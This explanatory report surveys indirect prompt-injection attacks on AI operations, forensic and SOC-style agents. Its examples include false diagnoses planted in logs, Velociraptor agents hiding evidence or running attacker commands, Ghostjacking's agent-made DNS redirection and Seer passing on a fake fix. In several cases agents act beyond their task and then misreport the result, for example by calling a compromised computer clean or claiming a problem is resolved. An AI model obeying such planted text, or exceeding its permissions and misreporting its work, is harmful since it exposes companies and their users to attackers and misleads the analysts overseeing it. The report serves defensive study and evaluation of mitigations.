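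In a breakdown of 20 failed attacks (the detailed results imply 18), the agent recognised an attack in only four. In nine, the planted text never reached the agent, and in the other seven the agent ignored it or gave it little weight.

All these figures count proposed changes, not break-ins, and an engineer or a fixed list of permitted repairs might still stop a change. One of the harmful fixes might also have done less harm than intended. On the social network, the agents proposed "downgrading" the web server to nginx 1.25.3 in all 20 trials, although the server ran a variant built on nginx 1.15.8, which is years older. The agents could have checked the proposed version against the running one, which they had access to.

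Two smaller tests used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best. In one, the agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. In the other, 30 failed logins within a minute triggered the alert, much as they would in a SOC, and the planted text gave a false reason for the failures. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials.

### True details in a false report

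In the worked example, the planted text mentioned the web server only in general terms, but the agent's report named the exact variant and version of the software, which the agent had found itself. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added such true details. They consider this especially worrying because a report full of correct local facts looks like the product of a real investigation.

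An outsider could probably have learned that version number by scanning the server, and the planted text in the failed-login test included it. Other reports contained details that outsiders can't normally see, such as the internal name of the web server's container.

The agents also filled gaps in the attacker's story. In one report, an agent linked the errors to a recent web server restart that the planted text had not mentioned. In another, an agent explained why failed encrypted connections would appear as 404 errors, which they don't, and this hid the weakest point of the diagnosis. In a third, an agent advised engineers to test the new software outside the live system first, which is normally good advice but here made a recommendation to install an attacker's software sound careful.

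The attacker writes one rough sentence about a system he can hardly see, and the agent turns it into a report that a colleague might have written. Pasquini and colleagues think such a report is more likely to get past human reviewers and automated checks by other models, but they did not test the reports on reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A reviewer who spot-checked the version number and the container name would find both correct and might trust the rest. Checking where the diagnosis came from would be more useful. If the report had cited the log entry behind each claim, the reviewer would have been led to a username containing advice about encryption.

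### Why detectors missed the text

The researchers also tested three prompt injection detectors: Microsoft's commercial service Prompt Shields, Meta's open model Prompt Guard 2, and the research method DataSentinel. Each detector checked every line of output before it reached the agent. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

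In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini think the detectors miss the planted text because it differs too much from the attacks in their training data, not because the detectors are broken. The text doesn't tell the model to change its task, and it appears among timestamps and error codes instead of ordinary prose.

The log format alone may be enough to hide an attack. Shah planted commands in cloud logs, and Prompt Shields flagged 1 of 32 while Google's Model Armor flagged none. When he submitted the same planted text without the surrounding log, the detectors caught it. A company that tests a detector on bare prompt injections could therefore badly misjudge how it will perform on the company's logs.

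### Newer models and later attacks

The 90% figure was measured on GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025), both several generations old by late 2026. Pasquini and colleagues published their work at USENIX Security in 2026 with the same two models. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still uses their result as its example of an attack on operations agents through telemetry.

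Shah's April 2026 experiment is the closest to an update. He gave eight models a debugging agent's tools and planted harmful commands in the logs they read. He presented many of these commands as approved fixes from the company's repair manual. His test software intercepted each command before it ran. GPT-4o issued the planted command word for word in 52.5% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160 trials.

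Some newer models are therefore much harder to steer, though Shah's tests differ from those of Pasquini and colleagues because he mixed crude injections with disguised ones and did not fit the text to an alert that the attacker had caused. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always refused an obvious override but always obeyed a command disguised by citing a fake procedure number.

Counting only exact copies of the planted command also misses some harm. In 19.4% of trials, Sonnet 4.6 issued other commands that Shah's software classed as dangerous, compared with none when the logs contained no planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then used the rest of the command to change a live setting. When prompted to investigate without carrying out fixes, seven of the eight models copied the planted command in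 fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

False fixes in error reports have also worked outside the laboratory, against agents that write software. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how Tenet Security sent fake reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from applications. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with an application's public key, which is visible in the website's code. Each fake report had a "Resolution" section that imitated Sentry's own advice and contained a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent ran the command. The agent could only retrieve reports through its connection to Sentry, but it had separate command-line access on the developer's computer.

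According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code. This shows that the method works on agents in everyday use in 2026, but not how often, because the number of assistants that read a fake report and ignored it is unknown. Sentry responded with a content filter, which, like other detectors, will have difficulty catching a malicious fix that looks ordinary.

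In 2026, Straiker, another security company, demonstrated a version much closer to the original. A web request planted text in the telemetry of a fictional coffee shop, and an operations agent with write access to the shop's live systems applied a malicious configuration. This was a single staged demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

### AIOpsShield

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it, without trying to recognise whether that text is an attack.

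Before deploying its agent, a company runs AIOpsDoom against its own application with a harmless marker word in place of the false diagnosis. It then searches all its telemetry for the marker to find the fields that outsiders can write to. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of affected record so that ordinary software can find those fields later. Setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel site.

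Once the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with a label and a number. A failed login with a false diagnosis in the username field becomes a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same label and number, so the agent can still tell one user who failed forty times from forty users who each failed once. The software leaves times and error codes unchanged, and staff can still read the original records.

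When the researchers repeated their attacks against agents protected by AIOpsShield, none succeeded. To test whether the defence impaired normal work, they gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve fault-finding tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

Both results are less conclusive than they look because AIOpsShield had mapped the application with the same tool that then attacked it, so its map already covered every field the attack was likely to reach. An attacker who found a page or a type of error that the tool had missed could still get text through. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because defenders can read their own source code and attackers usually can't. That advantage lasts only while defenders keep the map up to date, since a new version of the application may log something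 the map doesn't cover.

The test of whether AIOpsShield impairs normal diagnosis covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user. An agent can diagnose either without knowing what visitors typed. If a site crashed only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, replacing the name with "User#12" would hide the cause. The agent also failed five of the twelve tasks on every attempt, with or without AIOpsShield, so AIOpsShield could not have lowered its score on those tasks.

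The defence does not cover text that arrives through a malicious tool or a compromised supplier. A false diagnosis in a support ticket would presumably get past it too, because a ticket is not telemetry. Some records have no regular structure for a pattern to match, and the researchers advise people to check the patterns by hand even for records that do. An attacker can also still cause errors, and so influence when an alert goes off and which part of the site appears to be failing. For these reasons, Pasquini also recommends restricting what the agent can do and having a person confirm any high-stakes operation.

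AIOpsShield also depends on the agent not needing to read text written by outsiders. In a SOC, that text is often the evidence. Replacing a phishing email with a label, for example, would hide the attack from the agent.

The method does suit some security alerts. In the failed-login example, it would have replaced the username and left the true source address, which the server records itself. The agent would not have read about the payroll computer, so it would have had no reason to isolate it. Where the outsider's text is the evidence, a SOC could have ordinary software check the original for known signs of attack and give the agent only the result, much as Choi and colleagues recommend for claims inside malware files. The agent would then learn that a URL contained an SQL injection without reading the URL, but it would learn nothing about attacks the software did not recognise.

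## A forensic agent with control of endpoints

In the log experiments, outsiders could write only to the fields that a login page or website recorded. A forensic investigation often starts later, on a computer that an attacker already controls, and the attacker can write almost anything the investigator will read. Yusuke Nakajima, who works on incident response at the IT company NTT DATA, tested an AI agent as the investigator in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026. His agent could run commands on the computers it investigated, so planted text could affect those computers as well as its report.

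### From a scheduled task to the agent

The agent used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers at once. A client program on each computer, usually running with high privileges, carries out queries from a central server. The queries come in packages called artifacts. One artifact lists a Windows computer's scheduled tasks, which are commands that run at set times and which attackers often use to keep their malware running. Another runs any shell command the user supplies. An analyst launches both in the same way, so the write-access boundary lies between individual artifacts, within what looks like a tool for gathering evidence.

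Nakajima connected the agent to Velociraptor through MCP. He used an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, for the demonstrations because investigators, who handle confidential data and may work on isolated networks, may not want to send evidence to an outside company's model. His test network had a compromised Windows computer that could reach Linux systems.

Suppose an analyst asks the agent whether anything malicious is set to restart on the Windows computer. The attacker has created a scheduled task with a harmless-sounding name and put instructions for the agent in its arguments, the text that Windows passes to the task's program at launch. The agent launches the scheduled-task artifact, the client reads the list of tasks, and the agent receives the list, including the attacker's instructions, as a tool result.

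Velociraptor's developers warn that nobody can fully trust a client on a compromised computer, because an attacker may have altered it to hide or invent data. This attacker didn't need to alter the client, which accurately reported a real task.

In a second investigation, the analyst asked about suspicious network connections. Nakajima put the instructions in HTTP headers, lines of information a web server sends with each page. The agent read them during enrichment, when an investigator gathers background on items such as internet addresses. An agent that looks up an attacker's server can therefore read more of the attacker's text from outside the computer under investigation.

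### Why JSON did not keep data and instructions apart

MCP returns tool results in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and brackets to show where each value begins and ends. Velociraptor's output goes into a single text field. The public connector *mcp velociraptor* shows how much that field can hold: it turns the whole list of scheduled tasks, including file paths, arguments and user names, into one string. (Nakajima does not name the connector he used.)

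His planted text contained characters that looked like the end of this field and the start of another, followed by an order supposedly from a security administrator. He calls the method "boundary perturbation of structured data". He says the extra brackets cause parsing errors, which lead the agent to misjudge where the data ends.

The model, not the software, probably made the errors. A program that writes valid JSON escapes any quotation mark inside a value, so a parser can still find where the value ends. If the parser had failed, the agent would presumably have received an error message instead of the attacker's text. The model reads the JSON without a parser, so it can easily mistake a bracket inside the data for one that closes it.

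Measurements by Ye and colleagues support this reading. They trained a classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each piece of text. In four models, including the gpt-oss-120b that Nakajima tested, the classifier rated text written like a user's message as 76–88% user text on average, even when its tags marked it as tool output. In a separate experiment with 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the attempts rated least like user text to 70% for those rated most like it.

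Structured formats give some protection. *ToolHazard* (2026) compared the same kinds of attack in free text and in formats such as JSON, and found substantially higher success rates in free text. Nakajima's attack succeeded despite that protection. He reports no trials of the administrator's order without the brackets, so the false authority alone may explain much of the attack's success.

### Hidden evidence, a false lead and abuse of the tool

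Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes. In the first, the agent reported that its scan had finished and found no threat, although the attacker's task was in the list it had just read. In the second, the agent reported as malicious a legitimate task that updates the Microsoft Edge browser, and made up detailed reasons. An analyst who believed this might close the case with the wrong culprit and might also switch off browser updates.

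In the third, the agent used Velociraptor to run a program that gave the attacker control of the Windows computer with Velociraptor's higher privileges. It did the same on a connected Linux computer, and it sent sensitive data out through a Velociraptor function meant for consulting an outside AI service. Nakajima demonstrated these abuses but did not measure how often they work. They sometimes fail, because the model was more likely to recognise some versions as prompt injection.

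The attacker already controlled the Windows computer, and the attack gave them a way to reach the Linux computer too. Velociraptor gives each client its own cryptographic key so that a compromised computer can't send false data in another's name. The attacker got around that separation through the agent, which read text from the Windows computer and then sent a command to the Linux computer. Velociraptor accepted the command because the agent was entitled to send it. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used its valid permissions on behalf of an attacker who lacked them.

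### How the analyst's wording changed the result

Nakajima measured success rates only for the hiding attack. He tested four models with four wordings of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times, for 800 trials in all. Request A listed the steps to follow and the signs of an attack to look for, and required an answer in an exact JSON format. The other requests were progressively more casual, ending with Request D, which asked for a "quick look" and a one-sentence impression.

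| Model | A: strict JSON | B: concise evaluation | C: brief review | D: casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-235B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12% | 34% | 96% | 74% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0% | 44% | 72% | 88% |
| All four models | 3% | 47% | 76% | 65% |

The most striking change was in qwen3-235B, which never hid the evidence under request A but nearly always did under the others. A test with only one wording could have made this model look either safe or useless.

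Nakajima's slides give the result for request A as about 0% across all models, but gpt-oss-120B hid the evidence in 6 of 50 trials. The models with no failures could still fail occasionally, because a model that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure.

Casual wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini-2.5-flash failed 34% of the time with request C but never with the more casual request D. The gpt-oss-120B model also did better with D.

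Nakajima credits request A's fixed format and objectives, which left the model little room to change its answer or task. But A also differed in describing what suspicious tasks look like and in giving a sample answer that reported a threat. The planted text also called for a particular sentence, and A's format had no obvious place for it. An agent can follow the format and still hide an attack by answering that nothing is suspicious. Nakajima reports no test of planted text written to fit the format. In Pandey and Bhujang's log-labelling tests, constrained output did not stop false claims of authority.

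Other research has found that precise requests help, though not nearly as much. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time under the vaguest instructions and 44.0% under the most specific ones. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the two rates were 42.9% and 36.0%. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences work less well when a request lets outside content determine the action or details such as the recipient of a payment. Nakajima's requests A and D differ little in this respect, since both name the computer and the artifact. They differ mainly in the kind of answer the analyst wanted and the guidance on how to reach it.

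A strict answer format applies only to the agent's final answer, and an agent may make many tool calls before giving one. The hiding test could not show this limit. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a format check on an email agent with 649 attacks that had all worked without it, and 92 still worked when the check was the only defence. The model could put the attacker's instructions into a free-text field of a valid answer, or send the email directly, because it still had the tool for sending. Request A's format also includes a free-text field, for the agent's reasons. Nakajima did not measure whether the format prevents abuse of Velociraptor, which a company would need to know before relying on it for that purpose.

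### What the investigator role stops

Nakajima's demonstrations assumed that the agent had administrator permissions in Velociraptor. This is a realistic misconfiguration, because the setup instructions for *mcp velociraptor* create an account with the administrator role. Velociraptor's developers advise against granting that role just to make a program work, and they describe a key with that role as "effectively root on your entire server".

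Velociraptor offers several narrower roles. A reader can view collected results, and an analyst can also run queries on them. An investigator can collect new evidence from clients and start hunts, which run the same collection on many computers, but can't launch artifacts on the server or write new artifacts. A program that queries the server also needs a separate API role, which doesn't grant administrator rights.

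Nakajima found that the investigator role was usually enough for forensic work and prevented the abuses he had demonstrated. The server launches an artifact only if the user has the permissions it requires. Artifacts that run arbitrary commands require a permission that investigators lack, so the server refuses the request even if planted text has led the model to make it. Investigators also can't use the function that sent data to an outside AI service, because it runs on the server.

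The role did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or reporting false leads. The agent can do either by misreporting the list of scheduled tasks, which an investigator needs to read. Limiting the agent to reading results that someone else has collected would not help much, since those results would still contain the planted text.

Velociraptor's documentation confirms that the roles differ but promises less protection than Nakajima's result might suggest. The server checks permissions only when someone launches an artifact, which then runs on the endpoint with the client's full privileges. The developers therefore call the check "a launch gate, not a security boundary". Velociraptor's *Artifact Security* describes the restrictions as a best effort to avoid accidents and warns that an investigator has many ways to take over endpoints, for example by collecting memory or files that contain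 login secrets. An agent following planted text could collect such secrets too, though it would still need a way to get them to the attacker.

The developers also advise administrators to give the investigator role only to people they trust. An agent that may follow instructions found on the computer it is examining seems unlikely to meet that standard.

The checks have failed at least twice, neither time because of AI. An advisory from Velociraptor (2025) describes an artifact that updated a client's configuration without the extra permission check. Before version 0.74.3 fixed the flaw, an investigator could use the artifact to run commands and take over an endpoint. In July 2026, Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-64954* (2026) disclosed that analysts could launch collections reserved for investigators in versions before 0.77.2. A company that had limited its agent to one of these roles would have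 had weaker protection than it thought, and nothing in its own settings would have shown the problem.

The documentation describes a more restricted setup for people or programs that need only a few functions. An administrator marks selected artifacts as "basic" and gives the account permission to launch only those. If a task requires a shell command, the administrator can put it in an artifact that accepts no parameters, so the user can't substitute another command. An agent with this access could list scheduled tasks but could not request a computer's memory.

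Basic artifacts need some care, because the permission covers every basic artifact in the organisation, including any that run on the server. Limiting the agent to them also restricts its investigation. If it finds an unfamiliar file, it may need an artifact that nobody has approved, and a person would then have to run it.

### Read-only access and the conclusion

Nakajima argues in the talk's abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), that the risk arises whenever someone connects a forensic tool to an autonomous agent. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with a different tool. Their agent examined copies of disks through Autopsy, a forensic program whose MCP connector offered 18 tools, all read-only.

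One disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a planted note. The note imitated the output of an image classifier and identified the animals as triceratops. When the examiner asked for pictures classified as rhinos, Gemma-4-12b answered that there were none, but its answer mentioned the note, so an attentive examiner could have worked out what happened.

The researchers then gave the agent tools for writing files and fetching web pages. Another note led it to save a false warning on the examiner's computer that the evidence was corrupt. The agent also contacted a web address in a planted note, which in a real case could have alerted the suspect. The model identified the note as a possible attack before making the request, but made it anyway. Removing the two tools prevents both actions but does not change the answer about the photographs.

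These were single runs without success rates, and the notes misled larger models less often. In many other runs the agent never opened the note, which protected it but meant it missed part of the evidence.

Besides limited permissions and a strict format, Nakajima recommends that a person review the agent's answers with a checklist. The reviewer checks whether the answer has the required format, contains suspicious commands or operations, and stays within the expected scope. These checks could help catch abuse of the tool if the reviewer sees the answer before anything runs, but a false report that a computer is clean passes all three.

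The reviewer needs evidence from outside the model's summary to catch that report. Breitinger and colleagues tested one version of this. Autopsy's connector had returned every file as text, so their model could not see the photographs that contradicted the note. When they added a tool that supplied the images, Gemma-4-12b pointed out the contradiction, but the same change was not enough for the other model they tried.

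Ordinary software could provide a similar check for scheduled tasks. The data that *mcp velociraptor* requests includes the result of Windows' check of the digital signature on the program each task starts, and an attacker can't change that result by writing in the task's arguments. A rule could send every task that starts an unsigned program to an analyst, whatever the agent concluded. The rule would miss an attacker who scheduled one of Windows' own signed programs to do damage, so someone would still have to read the arguments for those tasks.

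## Ghostjacking: a blocked web request that changes DNS records

In Nakajima's tests, one tool both gathered evidence and ran commands. A company can instead use separate connections for reading security logs and changing settings, but give both to the same agent. Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, demonstrated the danger of this arrangement at the DEF CON 34 conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026, using a method it calls Ghostjacking. Its researchers sent a website a request that the firewall blocked. An AI agent later read the record of the block and pointed the site's domain at an attacker's server.

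Of the public cases, Ghostjacking comes closest to a security alert causing a harmful change in the infrastructure that protects a company. The agents were Cursor and Claude Code, which are coding assistants, not SOC products, but a SOC analyst could easily have given them the same task.

### From the block to the DNS change

Cloudflare filters web traffic for its customers and also hosts many customers' DNS records. A company that uses it for both has its log of blocked attacks and its DNS settings with one provider. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* between them describe five steps:

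1. The attacker sends the company's website a request that the WAF will reject, with planted text in the User-Agent header. The text imitates the output of a security scanner that has found a problem in the company's DNS.
2. The WAF blocks the request and logs it word for word.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked events. The agent fetches them through a connection that can only read, and the planted text arrives with them.
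4. The agent uses a second connection, which can write to Cloudflare's settings, to change one DNS record and add another.
5. The agent tells the analyst that it has resolved the issue.

Antipov (2026) reports that the WAF blocked the request every time Tenet checked. The agent carried out the attack by changing DNS. The title of Antipov's report, *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (roughly, "The firewall blocked an attack and then carried it out itself"), wrongly attributes the attack to the firewall. No account of the talk describes an agent changing a firewall rule.

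The planted text resembles the false diagnoses of Pasquini and colleagues, since it presents the agent with a problem and a fix. Their agents were looking for the cause of real errors, though, and a DNS problem would not explain why a firewall blocked a request. News accounts also differ on whether the analyst asked for a change. SC Media describes a user who asks the agent to review and fix errors, while SecurityWeek describes one who only asks for a review. A request to fix errors gives the agent a reason to change settings, and Nakajima's results showed how much the wording of a request can matter.

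### What control of DNS gives an attacker

The agent changed an A record, which links a name to a numerical address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. Someone who types the company's correct web address then arrives at the attacker's server. The attacker can show a copy of the login page and collect passwords, or pass the traffic on to the real site so visitors notice nothing. The browser's padlock offers little protection, because certificate issuers commonly accept control of a domain's DNS or website as proof of ownership.

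Tenet says the attack can also redirect email, which would give the attacker password-reset messages from other services. The domain's MX record names its mail servers. If it names a server under the company's own domain, the agent can divert the mail by changing that server's address. If it names a server at Google or Microsoft, the agent would have to change the MX record itself, and the accounts of the demonstration mention only A and CNAME records.

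An attacker who can change DNS records doesn't need to change the firewall's rules. The WAF keeps running with its settings intact while visitors send their passwords to a different server. Once the company discovers the change, it can restore the record in a minute, but other networks may keep using the altered record for hours, and the attacker still has the passwords. Unlike payroll staff who lose their connection, the visitors may have nothing to complain about, and the agent has told the analyst that the problem is solved.

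### Nine times out of ten

According to SC Media, the Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic had superseded by late 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that Tenet used the setup Cloudflare recommends. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's phrase, "9 times out of 10". None of these accounts gives the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to nearly 100% for ten trials, or 82% to 95% for a hundred.

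Even the low end would be a serious result. It is also surprising, because the same model never copied a planted command in Shah's experiment. The difference may be due to method, since Shah counted only exact copies and used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet could look for a text that worked.

Tenet partly automated that search. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers had one AI session attack another, with memory switched off so that neither had information about the other. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and the attacking session revised the text until the target complied. SecurityWeek doesn't link this process to a particular platform, so it is unclear whether the Cloudflare text came from it.

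An outsider could do the same by practising on his own copy of a common setup. Unlike Canale's adaptive attacker, he would need nothing from the victim until the text was ready. A company that tests its agent with a fixed list of known injections may therefore face harder attacks than the ones it tested.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* cautions against applying Tenet's success rate to other models or deployments. It also notes that every reported attack took place in a laboratory and that nobody has confirmed one against a company's live systems.

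### How many companies are exposed

Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. According to Antipov, Tenet based this count on 73 public documents connected with those companies and extrapolated from them to more than 15,000 organisations. Antipov also says 2,700 organisations have the vulnerable Cloudflare configuration, but this is probably a mix-up, because SC Media and SecurityWeek both give that number for exposed Datadog keys.

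Infosecurity Magazine claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, based on figures showing that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company can use Cloudflare without giving any agent access to it, and many that do use an agent will not have connected it to both services. Even the 48 only appear to have the setup the attack needs, and Tenet does not report changing the DNS records of any of them.

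Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported the company's launch less than two months before the talk. The success rate and the counts depend on Tenet's word, but the mechanism doesn't, since Pasquini and colleagues and Shah had already shown agents taking harmful fixes from logs.

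### An agent that vouches for the attacker

Tenet showed two variants, against the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry. Both use keys that companies publish in their websites' code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. With a Datadog key, the researchers created a fake urgent alert containing a command. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the command, which exposed passwords and cloud credentials.

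The Sentry variant grew out of Agentjacking, Tenet's earlier attack with fake error reports. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate for that attack and says agents obeyed even when told to ignore untrusted data. It is unclear what total the 85% is based on, because Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) gives the number of agents that acted on the reports (more than 100) but not the number that didn't.

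In Agentjacking, the coding agent read the attacker's report itself. In the newer version, another agent reads it first. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors for customers. When a developer's Cursor agent queries Sentry about an error, Seer reads the fake report and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor accepts the finding and runs the command. Antipov points out that Cursor never receives the original instruction directly.

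This makes the attack harder to filter. A company could mark every field that outsiders can write to, as AIOpsShield does, and still miss the attack, because the text that reaches Cursor comes from Sentry's own product. The fields would have to be marked before Seer reads the report, or Seer would have to include the source log entry for each claim in its output. Seer's rewriting may also remove whatever made the original text look suspicious.

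How much Seer's endorsement adds is unknown because the accounts give no success rate for this variant, and Agentjacking already worked well without it. The variant matters for a SOC because many designs use one agent to triage alerts and another to respond to them, partly for safety. In Tenet's demonstration, the attacker's fix passed from the first kind of agent to the second without trouble.

### What the platforms changed

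Tenet reported its findings to all three platforms in June 2026. Callahan (2026) writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry had added a filter for one specific attack text by 12 June but declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible". Coverage of the talk quotes neither Cloudflare nor Datadog, and includes only Tenet's summary, in SC Media, that the platforms accept this as "a design reality" that they cannot fix on their side.

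That argument is persuasive for the step where the agent reads the attacker's text, because a firewall log has to record what the attacker sent. It is less persuasive for the DNS change, at least for Cloudflare, which also runs the connection the agent used to make it. Cloudflare could hold any DNS change an agent requests until the account's owner confirms it, or give an agent's connection no access to DNS unless the customer asks for it.

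Tenet found a separate flaw in Claude Desktop, whose sandbox is supposed to stop the program from sending data to arbitrary servers. A malicious document could supply an access token from the attacker's own environment, and the gateway accepted it. Anthropic fixed this ordinary software bug before the talk, but the fix does not prevent the Cloudflare attack, in which each system accepted a request it was supposed to accept.

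### Removing one half of the combination

Tenet argues that all three cases happen because an AI trusts the outside data it reads and "the same AI can also act on it". Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), similarly says that once an agent can read a security log and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

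If that is right, removing either half should stop the attack. Suppose the analyst's agent had been able to read the firewall log but not write to Cloudflare. It would probably still have treated the planted finding as real, because the text and the model would have been the same. Without a tool for changing the DNS record, it would have given the analyst a false recommendation to change it. That is a much better outcome, provided the analyst doesn't follow the recommendation or paste it into another agent.

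The company would have to remove the permission, not only the tool, because coding agents can usually run commands on the user's computer. If a Cloudflare key with write access is stored there, the agent may be able to use it without the official connection.

Removing write access to the platform would not have helped against the Datadog and Sentry variants, because the agent acted through the command line. Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, suits these variants better. It blocks outbound connections by default, requires a person to approve commands, stops commands from reading stored credentials and instructs the agent to distrust tool output. Tenet's accounts describe no tests of the attacks with such restrictions in place, so the effects below are inferred from how each attack works.

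| Restriction | Blocked request (Cloudflare) | Fake alert (Datadog) | Fake error through Seer (Sentry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove write access to the platform | Stops the agent's DNS change | No effect | No effect |
| Block outbound connections, except to approved services | Little effect, because the agent needs Cloudflare to read the log | Stops the download of malicious code and the leak of credentials | Stops the download of malicious code |
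| Show a person the exact action before it runs | Stops the change if the person questions the new address | Stops the command if the person questions it | The same, though Seer's support makes questions less likely |

The Seer case also shows that Tenet's wording is too narrow. Seer read the attacker's report and Cursor ran the command, so no single agent had to do both. Tenet's claim holds only if "outside data" includes anything another agent writes after reading outside data. Splitting a log reader and a DNS editor into two agents therefore doesn't remove the risk if the second accepts the first one's conclusions.

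An approval prompt might have stopped the DNS change even with both connections in place, depending on what it displayed. SC Media says the write tool is called "execute". An analyst asked whether the agent may use "execute" to resolve a security finding would have little reason to refuse. If the prompt showed the record's name, its current address and the proposed one, the analyst could see that the agent was about to move the company's website while reviewing blocked requests. The analyst might still not recognise the new address, so ordinary software should look up its owner and add that to the prompt. The published accounts don't mention anyone approving the change in Tenet's tests, so the nine-in-ten figure may describe an agent that could act without approval.

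Tenet instead prefers software that monitors what an agent is about to do and stops it before it acts, which is the kind of product Tenet sells. Such software would face the same problem as the analyst. Companies change DNS records for good reasons, and the planted text supplies a plausible one, so the monitor would have to detect that this particular task called for no change.

Advisers at IANS recommend both of the simpler measures. They advise keeping any agent that reads logs or alerts read-only, with no access to DNS or identity systems, and having a person approve every change to DNS, domain registration or certificates. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity. If an agent uses an analyst's credentials, the DNS change is logged under the analyst's name, and the company may spend the first hours of its investigation questioning the analyst.

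## How often current models obey planted instructions

Most of the experiments on log reading and false diagnoses used older models such as GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini. Sonnet 4.6, which Tenet redirected nine times in ten, also has newer successors. Developers now train models specifically to resist indirect prompt injection, and the newest ones obey planted instructions much less often. Almost all the evidence for this improvement comes from general agents that handle email, edit code or browse the web, so a SOC has to judge how much of it applies to an agent that reads attack logs.

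### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, held a public competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

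Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, just before the agent read text from an outsider, which the participant supplied. In one scenario, a user asked for any urgent emails, and the participant had to plant a passage in a marketing email that would make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a SOC, the same manipulation applied to alerts would hide an attack.

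In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if a software check found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate the risk for a response agent, because a wrongly isolated server is offline whether or not the agent reports it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about half of those.

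Opus 4.5 obeyed planted instructions at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, as a SOC agent does, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. A model's general ability did little to predict how often attacks succeeded, and the developer's training seemed to matter more.

The participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that an outsider attacking a SOC would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made them less resistant. In a later test, Kimi K2 obeyed 30% of a set of proven attacks with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

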